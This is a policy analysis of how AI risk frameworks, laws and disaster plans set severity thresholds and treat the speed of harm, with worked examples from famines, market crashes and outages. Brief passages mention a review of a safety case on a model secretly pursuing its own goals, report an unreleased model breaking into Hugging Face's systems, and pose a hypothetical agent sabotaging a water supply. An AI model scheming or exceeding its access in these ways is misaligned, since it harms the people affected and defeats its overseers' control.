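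Numerical thresholds also make it harder for a developer to argue after the fact that a harm wasn't severe. If the threshold is 50 deaths and a model contributes to 60 in one attack, the developer can dispute the count or the cause, but it can't claim that 60 deaths are too few. The count may be hard to establish, as it was at Baga and in Haiti.

Google DeepMind's position is reasonable in principle, because a company that profits from a technology has a conflict of interest when it decides how much harm the public should tolerate. But the lack of a figure causes practical problems for anyone who has to check the company's claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers objected that nobody can review a claim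 about severe harm without knowing how much harm it covers. They had to adopt their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

A company can use a numerical threshold for severe harm and still respect society's right to decide, by adopting one that a legislature has chosen. Google DeepMind explained its position before California set such a threshold in SB 53, passed in September 2025. California's legislature doesn't represent everyone, but its members are elected, and their threshold gives reviewers something to test against.

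A risk tolerance requires both a severity threshold and an acceptable probability. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but outsiders can't tell from its definition what probability of 2,000 deaths the company would accept.

### Comparing deaths with dollars

A threshold that counts either deaths or dollars can cover both a massacre and a financial collapse, but it also implies a rough exchange rate between lives and money. The scale that Saeri and colleagues used ranks a loss of $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. OpenAI ranks $200 billion with about 2,000 deaths, or about $100 million per death, which is 1,000 times as much.

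These ratios aren't estimates of the value of a life. Someone who wants to catch two different kinds of harm can choose each cut-off separately, and some thresholds also count injuries. But the choice of cut-offs affects which harms an evaluator treats as equally bad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level of their scale may not be equivalent. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, although both fall in the top level.

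This makes the survey's most striking result harder to interpret. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. One expert may have been thinking of a million deaths and another of a $100 billion loss, which is much easier to imagine by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that respondents may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

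Financial losses also depend on when someone measures them. At the lowest point of the 2010 flash crash, the fall in market value was almost ten times the survey's catastrophic level, so the crash was a catastrophe if paper losses count. An hour later, the loss was below that level. A death toll rarely has this problem, because it can rise as people die of their injuries but falls only when someone corrects a mistake.

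### Equal totals, whatever the speed or place

Under a threshold that counts only totals, two events with the same total are equally severe, even if one happened much faster. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case describes two ordinary software failures that help show what such a threshold leaves out. In August 2012, faulty code at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more.

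Suppose a frontier AI system had caused both the Knight Capital loss and the CrowdStrike failure. Knight Capital's loss would fall below a $1 billion threshold, although the firm had almost no time to respond. CrowdStrike's would exceed it if lost business counts as a loss of property. Both would fall far below OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions". Under any of these thresholds, the CrowdStrike failure would count the same as a minor fault that slowed British computers slightly for ten years and also cost $2 billion, even though only the CrowdStrike failure could stop flights and medical appointments on a single morning.

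The experts' answers show how easily slow harms qualify when only the total matters. Even with practical safeguards in place, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. These included weapons, cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, the last three of which usually build up over years. The survey covered only the five years up to late 2030, so a harm that needed fifteen years to reach $100 billion would miss the top level.

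An absolute threshold also doesn't adjust for the size of the country affected. A loss of $1 billion is about 0.03% of the UK's annual output but more than a year's output in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the coast of central Africa. Similarly, two thousand deaths are about 0.9% of São Tomé and Príncipe's population of roughly 230,000, a share equivalent to around 600,000 people in the UK.

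### How "single incident" brings in time

OpenAI's compliance framework covers deaths and losses "arising from a single incident", a phrase from SB 53. This wording sets no time limit in hours or days, but harms that are concentrated in time still fit it more easily.

Suppose hospitals use an AI system to set insulin doses. A faulty update causes overdoses in 40 hospitals, and 60 patients die in one night. People would naturally call this a single incident, so it exceeds the threshold of 50 deaths. Now suppose there is no faulty update, but the system occasionally recommends a dangerous dose, and 60 patients die one at a time over three years. These look like 60 incidents with one death each, all far below the threshold. The two cases involve the same death toll, technology and type of error, and differ mainly in how the deaths are spread over time.

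The phrase "single incident" is a much weaker test than the suddenness criterion because it limits the number of starting points, not how long the damage takes. If someone releases a pathogen once and it kills 60 people over eight months, the release is still a single incident. The two tests often agree, because harm from many separate starting points usually takes longer to accumulate, but they give different results in an epidemic.

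People can also disagree about how to count incidents, just as they can about how to count outcomes under Peterson's definition of catastrophe. In the insulin example, a lawyer for the patients could argue that one design flaw caused all 60 deaths, so the whole three years should count as a single incident. The developer would prefer to count 60 incidents. A similar dispute went to court after the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001. The leaseholder and its insurers disagreed over whether the two aircraft had caused one insured event or two, because the policies paid up to about $3.5 billion for each event. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, whose policies had different wording.

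Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, often avoid such arguments by writing an "hours clause" into their contracts. The clause may, for instance, count all the losses that a storm causes within 72 hours as one event. This time limit is explicit but arbitrary. SB 53 has no equivalent, so regulators and courts would have to decide how much time a single incident can cover.

### A threshold of 5% of GDP

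Ireri and colleagues set their economic threshold at 5% of the affected country's annual GDP to account for differences between places. They argue that the cut-offs in company policies are so high that most African countries could never recover from a loss of that size. Such a loss would go beyond critical harm and threaten the country's existence, so an evaluator who tested only for losses that large would miss many smaller ones that were already disastrous.

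Their main example is a $200 billion loss in Kenya and the same loss in the UK. The table below applies their GDP figures to this loss, to SB 53's $1 billion and to their own threshold.

| | Kenya | UK | São Tomé and Príncipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP | $130 billion | $3.6 trillion | $822 million |
| $1 billion as a share of GDP | 0.8% | 0.03% | 122% |
| $200 billion as a share of GDP | 154% | 5.6% | About 24,000% |
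| 5% of GDP | $6.5 billion | $180 billion | $41 million |

The $200 billion loss would exceed a year and a half of Kenya's output. Ireri and colleagues expect it to exhaust the country's $10 billion in foreign reserves, put its currency at risk of collapse and probably require an international bailout lasting decades. The UK could use its $175 billion in reserves, borrow the remaining $25 billion and rely on insurance for a significant part of the cost. They think the UK would probably recover much sooner, without any threat to its institutions or currency.

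The conclusion is sound, but foreign reserves are poor evidence for it. Central banks hold reserves mainly to support the currency and pay for imports and foreign debts, and a government wouldn't normally empty them to rebuild roads and factories. A loss of exactly 5% of GDP would be $6.5 billion for Kenya, or 65% of its reserves, and $180 billion for the UK, slightly more than all of its reserves. Judged by reserves, Kenya would therefore look better prepared than the UK. The UK is better prepared because it can borrow very large sums in its own currency.

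The 2010 earthquake in Haiti caused about $7.8 billion in damage and losses, roughly 120% of the country's GDP. Chile's earthquake that year caused about $30 billion, around four times as much, but this was less than a fifth of Chile's GDP. On economic damage alone, OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars would exclude both earthquakes, while a threshold of 5% of GDP would include them.

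Ireri and colleagues chose 5% as a loss that a country would probably recover from, but that is large enough to exclude many lesser risks. They call the exact figure debatable and are willing to adjust it if it misses extreme cases. They don't compare it with records of past losses, which would show how often countries lose 5% and how long they take to recover.

### Does a relative threshold make suddenness redundant?

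Small economies often have weaker institutions and less access to credit, so a threshold that falls with GDP tends to be lower where people are less able to cope. Arguably, such a threshold already accounts for vulnerability. Evaluators could then drop a separate test of whether a harm overwhelms coping capacity, because it would count the same weakness twice.

This argument is flawed because a country's ability to respond depends on more than the size of its economy. India's economy is about as large as the UK's, so 5% of GDP is a similar sum in both, but India's output per person is about a twentieth of the UK's. The threshold also doesn't depend on whether anyone can trace a disease or restart a power grid, or how long that would take.

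The two tests also give different results for slow losses. Suppose an AI system used across Kenya's tax offices makes small errors in favour of people who cheat, and the country loses 6% of its current GDP over fifteen years. The total is $7.8 billion, above the $6.5 billion threshold. But the annual loss is only $520 million, or 0.4% of GDP. If the economy grows by 5% a year, it roughly doubles in that time, and the annual loss falls to about 0.2% of GDP. The government also has time to audit the system in the second year or replace it in the fifth.

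If Kenya lost the same $7.8 billion in one month, the loss would equal 72% of the country's normal monthly output. Firms would miss payrolls, and the government would have to find emergency funds before officials knew what had gone wrong. The two losses are equally severe under the relative threshold, but the suddenness criterion would probably count only the one-month loss.

Ireri and colleagues recommend a threshold of "5% of annual GDP in economic loss or damage". If an evaluator takes "annual" to mean that the loss must occur within one year, the slow loss of 0.4% a year falls below the threshold, and the suddenness criterion isn't needed to exclude it. But Ireri and colleagues added suddenness because some harms would otherwise meet the thresholds over a much longer period, so they evidently don't read the definition this way. Even a one-year limit would treat a loss spread over twelve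 months like a loss in a single day, although a ministry could do a great deal in twelve months.

A relative threshold partly serves the purpose of the suddenness criterion, because loss as a share of GDP is a crude measure of the load on institutions. However, it doesn't measure response time, and it can miss fast harms that cause severe disruption. If a failure in Kenya's mobile payment systems cost 4% of GDP in three days, shops and clinics might be unable to buy supplies, but the loss would be too small to qualify.

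### Objections to relative thresholds

Ireri and colleagues round the threshold for São Tomé and Príncipe to $40 million, which is very low for a category meant to contain only extreme harms. In 2016, hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, far less than 0.1% of Bangladesh's GDP. The same theft from São Tomé and Príncipe would be about twice its threshold for severe harm. A single criminal gang with no unusual ability could therefore cause a severe harm in the smallest economies.

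A theft of 10% of GDP would be a disaster for the country that suffered it, so the low figure is less of a problem than it seems. A more serious difficulty is that very small economies often suffer large losses relative to their GDP. The Caribbean island of Dominica suffered losses equal to about 90% of its GDP from a storm in 2015 and more than 200% from a hurricane two years later. A threshold that ordinary hazards cross so easily doesn't identify exceptional harms. The taxonomy's amplification condition excludes the storms, but an evaluator would still have to consider many modest frauds and software failures.

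A threshold of 5% of GDP is very high in the largest economies. In the US it is about $1.5 trillion, so a loss of $1 trillion wouldn't qualify, although it is several times OpenAI's minimum of "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If that minimum means $200 billion, the two thresholds are equal in an economy of $4 trillion. An evaluator could avoid excluding losses that large by using whichever threshold is lower in each country.

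Whether a loss reaches the threshold also depends on how it is divided among countries. If a shared payment system fails and costs ten countries with GDPs of $100 billion $2 billion each, every country loses 2% of its GDP and none reaches the threshold. If one of them bore the whole $20 billion loss, it would lose 20%. Evaluators would need to test regional losses separately, especially where neighbouring countries depend on the same banks or power lines.

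The most serious objection concerns people who produce little that GDP measures. Ireri and colleagues scale economic losses to each country's economy but use the same number of deaths everywhere. With a cut-off of 2,000 deaths, the equivalent economic loss per death is about $20,000 in São Tomé and Príncipe and $90 million in the UK. A much smaller economic loss therefore ranks with the same number of deaths in the poorer country.

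Because deaths are counted separately, a poor person's death counts as much as a rich person's. But this doesn't help people who survive and lose their livelihoods. Suppose an AI advisory service gives a million Kenyan farmers bad planting advice, and each loses a year's income of $400. Their combined loss is $400 million, about 0.3% of GDP, which is so far below the threshold that the failure wouldn't qualify unless thousands of people also died or were gravely injured. A failure at a few large banks in Nairobi could reach $6.5 billion while leaving most households with enough to eat. Basing the threshold on national output corrects for the income difference between Kenya and the UK, but not for the difference between rich and poor Kenyans. The farmers' loss would be the larger one if the measure were how many people lose most of a year's income.

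## Speed tests in company policies, laws and emergency plans

Scale thresholds don't measure how quickly harm happens, but several companies and governments have a separate rule for speed. Ireri and colleagues make speed a necessary condition, so a slow harm can't be a severe AI risk however many people it kills. OpenAI and Meta count a slow harm as severe if nobody can remedy it. The EU treats speed as one of several features that make a risk more serious, and US disaster planners use it to decide when to send federal help before anyone has asked for it.

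Leaving amplification aside, the African taxonomy by Ireri and colleagues requires a harm to be both large enough and fast. OpenAI requires a harm to be large enough and either fast or impossible to remedy, and it sets three other conditions. A large, slow harm that nobody can remedy therefore fails the African taxonomy's test but can pass OpenAI's.

### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to focus on Tracked Categories, which are areas of capability, such as biology and cybersecurity, in which the company tests its major new models and prepares safeguards. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists five criteria for risks the company should prepare for.

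The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace how frontier AI would lead to the harm. It must be measurable by testing a model, and severe by OpenAI's threshold. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. This last condition serves roughly the same purpose as amplification but is easier to meet. If AI raises an attack's death toll from 5,000 to 9,000, the attack fails the but-for test, but it can still be net new if the attacker couldn't have killed 9,000 people without AI.

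OpenAI's fifth criterion is that the risk must be "instantaneous or irremediable". It defines this as an outcome whose severe harms, "once realized", are "immediately felt" or are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

The phrase "once realized" means that speed is measured from the outcome, so a weapon that takes two years to build but kills in a minute still counts as instantaneous. But OpenAI doesn't specify what the outcome is. It could be the event that starts the damage, such as the release of the pathogen in an engineered epidemic. Most deaths would then come months later, and the harm wouldn't be instantaneous. If the outcome is the thousands of deaths themselves, people feel them as soon as they have happened, so even a harm that took thirty years would count and the word "instantaneous" would exclude nothing.

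OpenAI doesn't put a number on "immediately". A strict reading would require thousands of casualties at almost the same moment, which describes an explosion but few other harms. The word "felt" means that someone must also notice the harm. If hackers hide faulty code in a power grid and wait a year to use it, nobody feels the harm until the power fails. OpenAI also doesn't compare the speed of a harm with anyone's ability to respond, so a fast harm that a city's hospitals could manage still counts as instantaneous.

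Because of the "or", the test excludes only harms that are both slow and remediable. A slow harm qualifies if it has no remedy, and a fast harm qualifies even if people can easily put it right. If paper losses count as economic damage, the flash crash of 2010 was severe by OpenAI's threshold and close to instantaneous, although prices soon recovered.

"Remediate" is the hardest word to interpret. If it means to repair, every death is irremediable, so any risk of thousands of deaths meets the fifth criterion, however slowly they occur. The criterion would then matter mainly for economic losses. If it means to stop the harm still to come, a slow series of deaths meets the criterion only when nobody can interrupt it. Suppose a contaminated medicine kills ten people a day for a year, or 3,650 in all, and a recall would end the deaths. This case meets the criterion under the first meaning but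 not the second, because a recall could have prevented most of the deaths. The word "inevitable" supports the second meaning, because it describes harm that hasn't happened yet.

"Feasible" doesn't specify who has to carry out the remedy. A hospital in London may stock an antidote that a rural clinic in Malawi can't get, so the same poisoning could be remediable in one place and not in the other. A remedy may also exist but cost more than any government will pay. Ireri and colleagues' word "ordinary" raises the same problem, but they at least discuss weak states at length.

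### How OpenAI and Meta apply it

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it sees a "potentially irremediable" risk that AI capabilities will accelerate in a way that is hard to follow. The definition of Critical, its highest risk level, is one of the few places where its framework puts a number on speed. A model reaches that level if it produces an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI worries that new risks would then emerge faster than its staff could identify and mitigate them. This again compares how fast a harm grows with how fast people can respond, but the speed here is that of AI progress, and the damage could come later.

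Speed alone doesn't determine how OpenAI classifies a risk. The same revision moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, even though a nuclear explosion is about as sudden as a harm can be. OpenAI explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material is hard to obtain.

OpenAI says that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) partly informed its criteria. Meta's four criteria required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI kept Meta's definition of the last criterion almost unchanged, replaced "catastrophic impacts" with "severe harms", and added that a risk must be measurable.

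One outcome on Meta's own list of catastrophic outcomes, widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams, is hard to reconcile with the criterion. The damage isn't instantaneous, because a scammer may spend months winning a victim's trust and the total accumulates from many separate losses. Banks and police can also interrupt such scams, even if they rarely recover the money. The outcome qualifies only if "irremediable" means that victims can't get their losses back.

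For a policy about preparation, a condition that a harm be either sudden or without remedy works better than a requirement of speed alone. People have no time to respond to a sudden harm, and nothing they do will help against one without a remedy, even if it unfolds slowly. The useful work therefore has to come before either kind of harm begins. Ireri and colleagues' taxonomy is also meant for deciding what to prepare for, so there is no good reason for it to leave out slow harms that nobody could stop.

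### Why did OpenAI drop persuasion?

OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks in the 2023 version of its framework. It removed persuasion in the April 2025 revision, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI now handles persuasion through other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of influence operations.

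OpenAI said only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming the criterion they failed. The same sentence refers to the framework's definition of severe harm, which suggests that the size of the harm was at least part of the reason. A manipulated election needn't kill anyone, and its cost in dollars is very hard to estimate. That difficulty could also mean that persuasion fails the requirement that a risk be measurable. Persuasion may also have been considered too slow. Propaganda usually works over months, and voters can often undo its effects at the next election, so it might well be neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

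OpenAI added that many problems of persuasion need society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts this for some aspects of persuasion but not the most extreme. OpenAI had originally reserved its Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The commentary argues that no society could deal with such a model, even with advance warning, and that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

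This objection is strong because it uses the framework's own logic. If a model could persuade almost anyone of anything, it could also persuade the people responsible for correcting the damage. The harm might then be irremediable even if it developed over years. OpenAI could reply that no model is close to that level, but tracking is meant to detect when one gets close.

OpenAI excludes manipulation from the framework it designed for itself. Its later, separate compliance framework of May 2026, written for regulators, lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

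The compliance framework's definition of systemic risk doesn't require a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. The Preparedness Framework appears to have kept the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable" so far. On 18 August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) focuses on monitoring, alignment and security during training, and doesn't mention the criteria for choosing which risks to track.

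OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version of the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 5 November, the company was still using the framework's Critical level to classify a model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### Speed as an aggravating factor in the EU

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security separates the characteristics that make a risk systemic from those that only contribute. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and users that depend on a model.

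One of the contributing characteristics is "high velocity", which means that a risk can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations. This is close to Ireri and colleagues' idea of harm that overwhelms governance capacity, because both compare the harm with the response. But a risk doesn't need high velocity to be systemic. The same list includes risks that are difficult or impossible to reverse, that set off other risks, or that a small number of actors can trigger.

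A company following the Code can't dismiss a risk simply because it is slow. It must also assess four named risks whatever their speed: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The disadvantage is that the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give velocity or set a threshold in hours or days. One company could treat a fast risk as far more serious than a slow one while another barely distinguishes between them, and both would comply.

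### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code and California's SB 53 are much more precise about timing once something has gone wrong, because both set deadlines for a company's first report to the authorities.

| Rule | What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
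| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

California's shortest deadline depends on how soon someone could be hurt, so it fits the suddenness criterion better than the EU's, which depends on whether the damage is irreversible. A harm that doubles every three days grows 32-fold in 15 days but only by about a quarter in 24 hours.

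The deadlines limit only part of the response time. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved, under the Code, or from when it discovers the incident, under SB 53. If a model starts to cause harm in January and the company discovers this in December, a report later that month can still be on time. The authorities then need time to decide what to do and to act.

Most of the reporting triggers in both the AI Act and SB 53 also require that harm has already occurred, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). Under SB 53, for instance, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm. Yet the theft itself could serve as a warning weeks before anyone misuses the model, and that time is lost if companies only have to report after someone is injured.

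In August 2026, OpenAI set much shorter limits for training and testing its most capable models. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Detection and decision together should then take about an hour. That would still have been too slow for the Slammer worm, but an outsider could compare this response time with the speed of a threat.

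### When federal help shouldn't wait

In the United States, the government's response to a disaster depends partly on how quickly the disaster unfolds. Normally a governor asks the president for federal aid only when local and state services can't cope. Waiting for that request delays aid, so federal planners wrote a separate procedure for the worst disasters.

The *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) to the National Response Framework, the federal guide to disaster response, defines a catastrophic incident as one that causes extraordinary levels of casualties, damage or disruption. It adds that such an incident "almost immediately exceeds" the resources normally available to state, tribal, local and private-sector authorities in the area. Federal agencies can then send critical supplies and teams before they know everything people need. The annex changes the order in which agencies act but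 doesn't create new legal powers.

This definition combines size, speed and capacity, so it is the closest official counterpart to the suddenness criterion. It also specifies whose capacity the incident must exceed, which Ireri and colleagues do not. "Almost immediately" is vague, but officials who apply it during a disaster can see whether hospitals and shelters are full.

An earlier version of the annex was in force when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, but the Department of Homeland Security never activated it. Officials later argued that it was meant for disasters with little or no notice, whereas forecasters had warned of Katrina more than two days ahead. These officials were treating warning time as the test. Katrina met the definition as worded, because the flood exceeded local resources within hours regardless of the forecast. The misunderstanding delayed the response to the kind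 of disaster the annex was written for.

In 2006, Congress passed a law to reform emergency management after Katrina. Its definition of a catastrophic incident requires extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption but doesn't mention speed.

Excluding slow harms does less damage in this setting than in a research agenda, because a state that suffers a slow disaster can still ask for federal aid in the normal way. A slow harm that doesn't meet Ireri and colleagues' criterion no longer qualifies for scarce testing effort, and there may be nobody else to test for it.

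### A proposal for international escalation

Governments also have to decide when an AI incident in one country needs a response from others. Gomez and colleagues, most of whom work with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, propose eight criteria for this. An assessor can "escalate" an incident for international coordination, issue an "alert" so that countries share information or support, or "discard" it if it needs no international response.

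The assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it is within the framework's scope. Some events then warrant immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control. For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier cases with the same root cause, which can be assessed together, and rates the type and severity of harm. The remaining criteria are whether containment needs international coordination, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether the incident was a near miss that reveals a wider weakness.

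Speed isn't one of the eight criteria. Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible dimensions, including "propagation velocity", which they merged into the question about international containment. They considered speed relevant to urgency but not enough to decide whether to escalate. They kept irreversibility as a separate criterion, which an assessor judges by asking whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state.

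Speed still influences the list of events that warrant immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions for acting before any harm occurs, one of which is a narrow window for intervention. The others are that severe, irreversible harm is highly probable and that no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects.

Of ten incidents tested against the criteria, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. Speed did not predict the result. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. This was one of the fastest incidents, but it led only to an alert because little harm had followed. Psychological harm from conversations with chatbots had no clear beginning, yet it led to escalation. OpenAI had estimated that about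 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

The chatbot case also exposes a weakness in the framework. Gomez and colleagues report that the case passed the severity test once they grouped many interactions together, but didn't reach the required level in any single category of harm on their numerical scale. The same was true of sexualised deepfakes made with the Grok chatbot, which users produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. Both cases were therefore escalated because the assessors judged the total to be severe, and other assessors might disagree. The researchers tested the criteria on ten incidents that they chose and classified themselves, which can reveal gaps in the criteria but can't show how often they would lead to the right decision.

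Gomez and colleagues call continuing harms of this kind "standing conditions". A framework designed for separate events either flags them permanently or never flags them. They propose measuring the usual level of harm and escalating when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, as banks already do with fraud losses. Like the discontinuity reading of suddenness, this method detects a break from an earlier baseline. It would miss a harm that was severe from the start and never changed, unless someone also set a maximum acceptable level.

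### One harm over eighteen months

Suppose an attacker tells a frontier AI agent to sabotage a city's water supply. Without further supervision, the agent breaks into the utility's control system and alters the water treatment so that lead leaches from old pipes. Over eighteen months, 3,000 children suffer permanent brain damage, about 167 a month. The utility could prevent further injuries by restoring the treatment. Suppose also that nobody could have done this without AI.

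Under Ireri and colleagues' taxonomy, the case involves enough grave injuries and meets the amplification condition, but suddenness is harder to establish. At a steady rate, 80% of the damage takes a little over 14 months. If routine tests would let the utility find and fix the problem within six months, 1,000 children would be injured but officials could still protect the other 2,000, so the harm isn't sudden for that city. In a city that never tests its water, the response comes too late, so the harm could qualify if suddenness means outpacing the response. An evaluator who took "rapidly" in its everyday sense would exclude both cities.

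OpenAI applies its criteria to whole categories of risk, and it already tracks cyberattacks. But if it had to decide whether harms like this one justified tracking, the answer would depend on what "remediate" means. The injuries are irremediable if the word means repairing the damage, but they would not qualify if it means stopping further harm, because the utility can make the water safe.

The table compares this harm with a version in which another poison gravely and permanently injures the same 3,000 children in one weekend.

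| Framework | Role of speed | Over eighteen months | In one weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireri and colleagues | Necessary condition | Qualifies only if "sudden" means too fast for local institutions | Qualifies |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | One half of an either-or condition | Depends on the meaning of "remediate" | Qualifies |
| EU Code | Aggravating factor | Covered, with irreversibility as a contributing factor | Covered, with velocity as a further factor |
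| SB 53 | None in the definition of catastrophic risk | Covered if the break-in counts as a single incident | Covered |
| US *Catastrophic Incident Annex* | Trigger for faster federal help | Doesn't qualify | May qualify if hospitals are overwhelmed |
| Gomez and colleagues | A sign of urgency | Depends on severity and effects abroad | The same, but more urgent |

The reporting rules do little to protect the children in the slow case. If the AI company first learns of its model's role after eighteen months, it can meet a deadline of 24 hours or 15 days without preventing any injuries. Regular water tests would protect far more of these children. In the weekend case, tests every few months would be useless, and the city would need automatic sensors that shut off the water.

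## Slow harms that the criterion leaves out

Under the African taxonomy, the slow poisoning isn't a severe AI risk in a city whose routine tests would catch it early enough to protect most of the children. The case for leaving out slow harms rests on three premises:

1. A slow harm leaves people time to respond.
2. Institutions use that time.
3. Slow harms need different methods of assessment from fast ones.

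Ireri and colleagues conclude that such harms belong in another category, the societal impacts of AI. They state versions of the first and third premises but not the second. Their argument depends on the second, because extra time makes a harm easier to manage only if someone acts.

### Somalia's famine of 2011

In August 2010, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and a UN food security unit warned that La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific, would probably bring poor rains to Somalia that autumn. The rains failed. In March 2011, both groups warned that parts of the south could face famine if the spring rains also failed, and those rains were very poor. On 7 June, FEWS NET called the emergency in the eastern Horn of Africa the most severe food crisis in the world. The UN declared a famine in two areas of southern Somalia on 20 July, eleven months after the first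 warning, and extended the declaration to other areas in August and September. The famine officially ended in February 2012.

Donors gave far too little during those eleven months, and large amounts of aid arrived only after the declaration. A famine declaration is a poor trigger for a response because it requires evidence that many people are already dying. One of its conditions is a death rate of at least two people per 10,000 each day, which means 100 deaths a day in a district of 500,000 people.

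Checchi and Robinson (2013), in a study for FEWS NET and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, estimated that the food crisis in Somalia killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, including about 133,000 children under five. Deaths peaked at around 30,000 a month between May and August 2011, and roughly half of the people died before the UN declared a famine.

The famine killed an average of about 450 people a day for nineteen months, a slightly faster rate than 3,000 deaths in a week. It was therefore sudden when judged by the concentration of deaths, but not when judged by warning time, because the first alert came nine months before deaths peaked. Even if food had taken six months to reach the south, an effort begun in August 2010 would have delivered it by February 2011, before the worst months. An evaluator who compared the speed of the harm with the time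 donors needed to respond, ignoring the time they wasted, might well have classified the famine as slow.

Restrictions on aid contributed to the delay, along with neglect. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and restricted or expelled aid agencies. The World Food Programme had withdrawn from most of the area in early 2010. US counter-terrorism law also made charities fear prosecution if al-Shabaab took some of their aid. The United States eased these rules only in August 2011, after the famine had begun.

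The same drought hit Kenya and Ethiopia, where governments functioned and aid agencies could reach most people, and neither country had a famine. When drought returned to Somalia in 2016 and 2017, donors acted much earlier and the UN didn't declare a famine, although researchers still estimated tens of thousands of additional deaths. Institutions can use a long warning, but they are least likely to do so where the state is weak or absent. Ireri and colleagues designed their taxonomy for those places, where the assumption that slow harm is easier to manage is weakest.

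### Why institutions wait

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call such problems "creeping crises". A creeping crisis threatens something that a society values or depends on, develops over time and across places, and produces smaller warning events along the way. Public attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities do too little. Antibiotic resistance is an example. Because a creeping crisis has no clear beginning, officials don't have to act on any particular day, and each of them can reasonably attend to something more urgent.

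The concept of a creeping crisis explains how a visible threat can go unaddressed, but it can't show how often this happens. The definition requires an inadequate response, so it excludes slow problems that governments solve early. Someone who studied only creeping crises would conclude that institutions always fail to deal with slow threats.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, offer evidence of a more specific cause. They compared US government spending on natural disasters with county-level votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

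A politician who acts early on a slow harm faces a similar problem, because voters notice a rescue more easily than a disaster that was prevented. But most of the disasters in the study were fast, so the finding also implies that governments will prepare too little for sudden harms. A sudden harm eventually forces them to respond, though, while a slow one may never produce a day dramatic enough to do so. In Somalia, politicians in the countries that could have paid for food had even less incentive to act, because the people who were starving could not vote in those countries.

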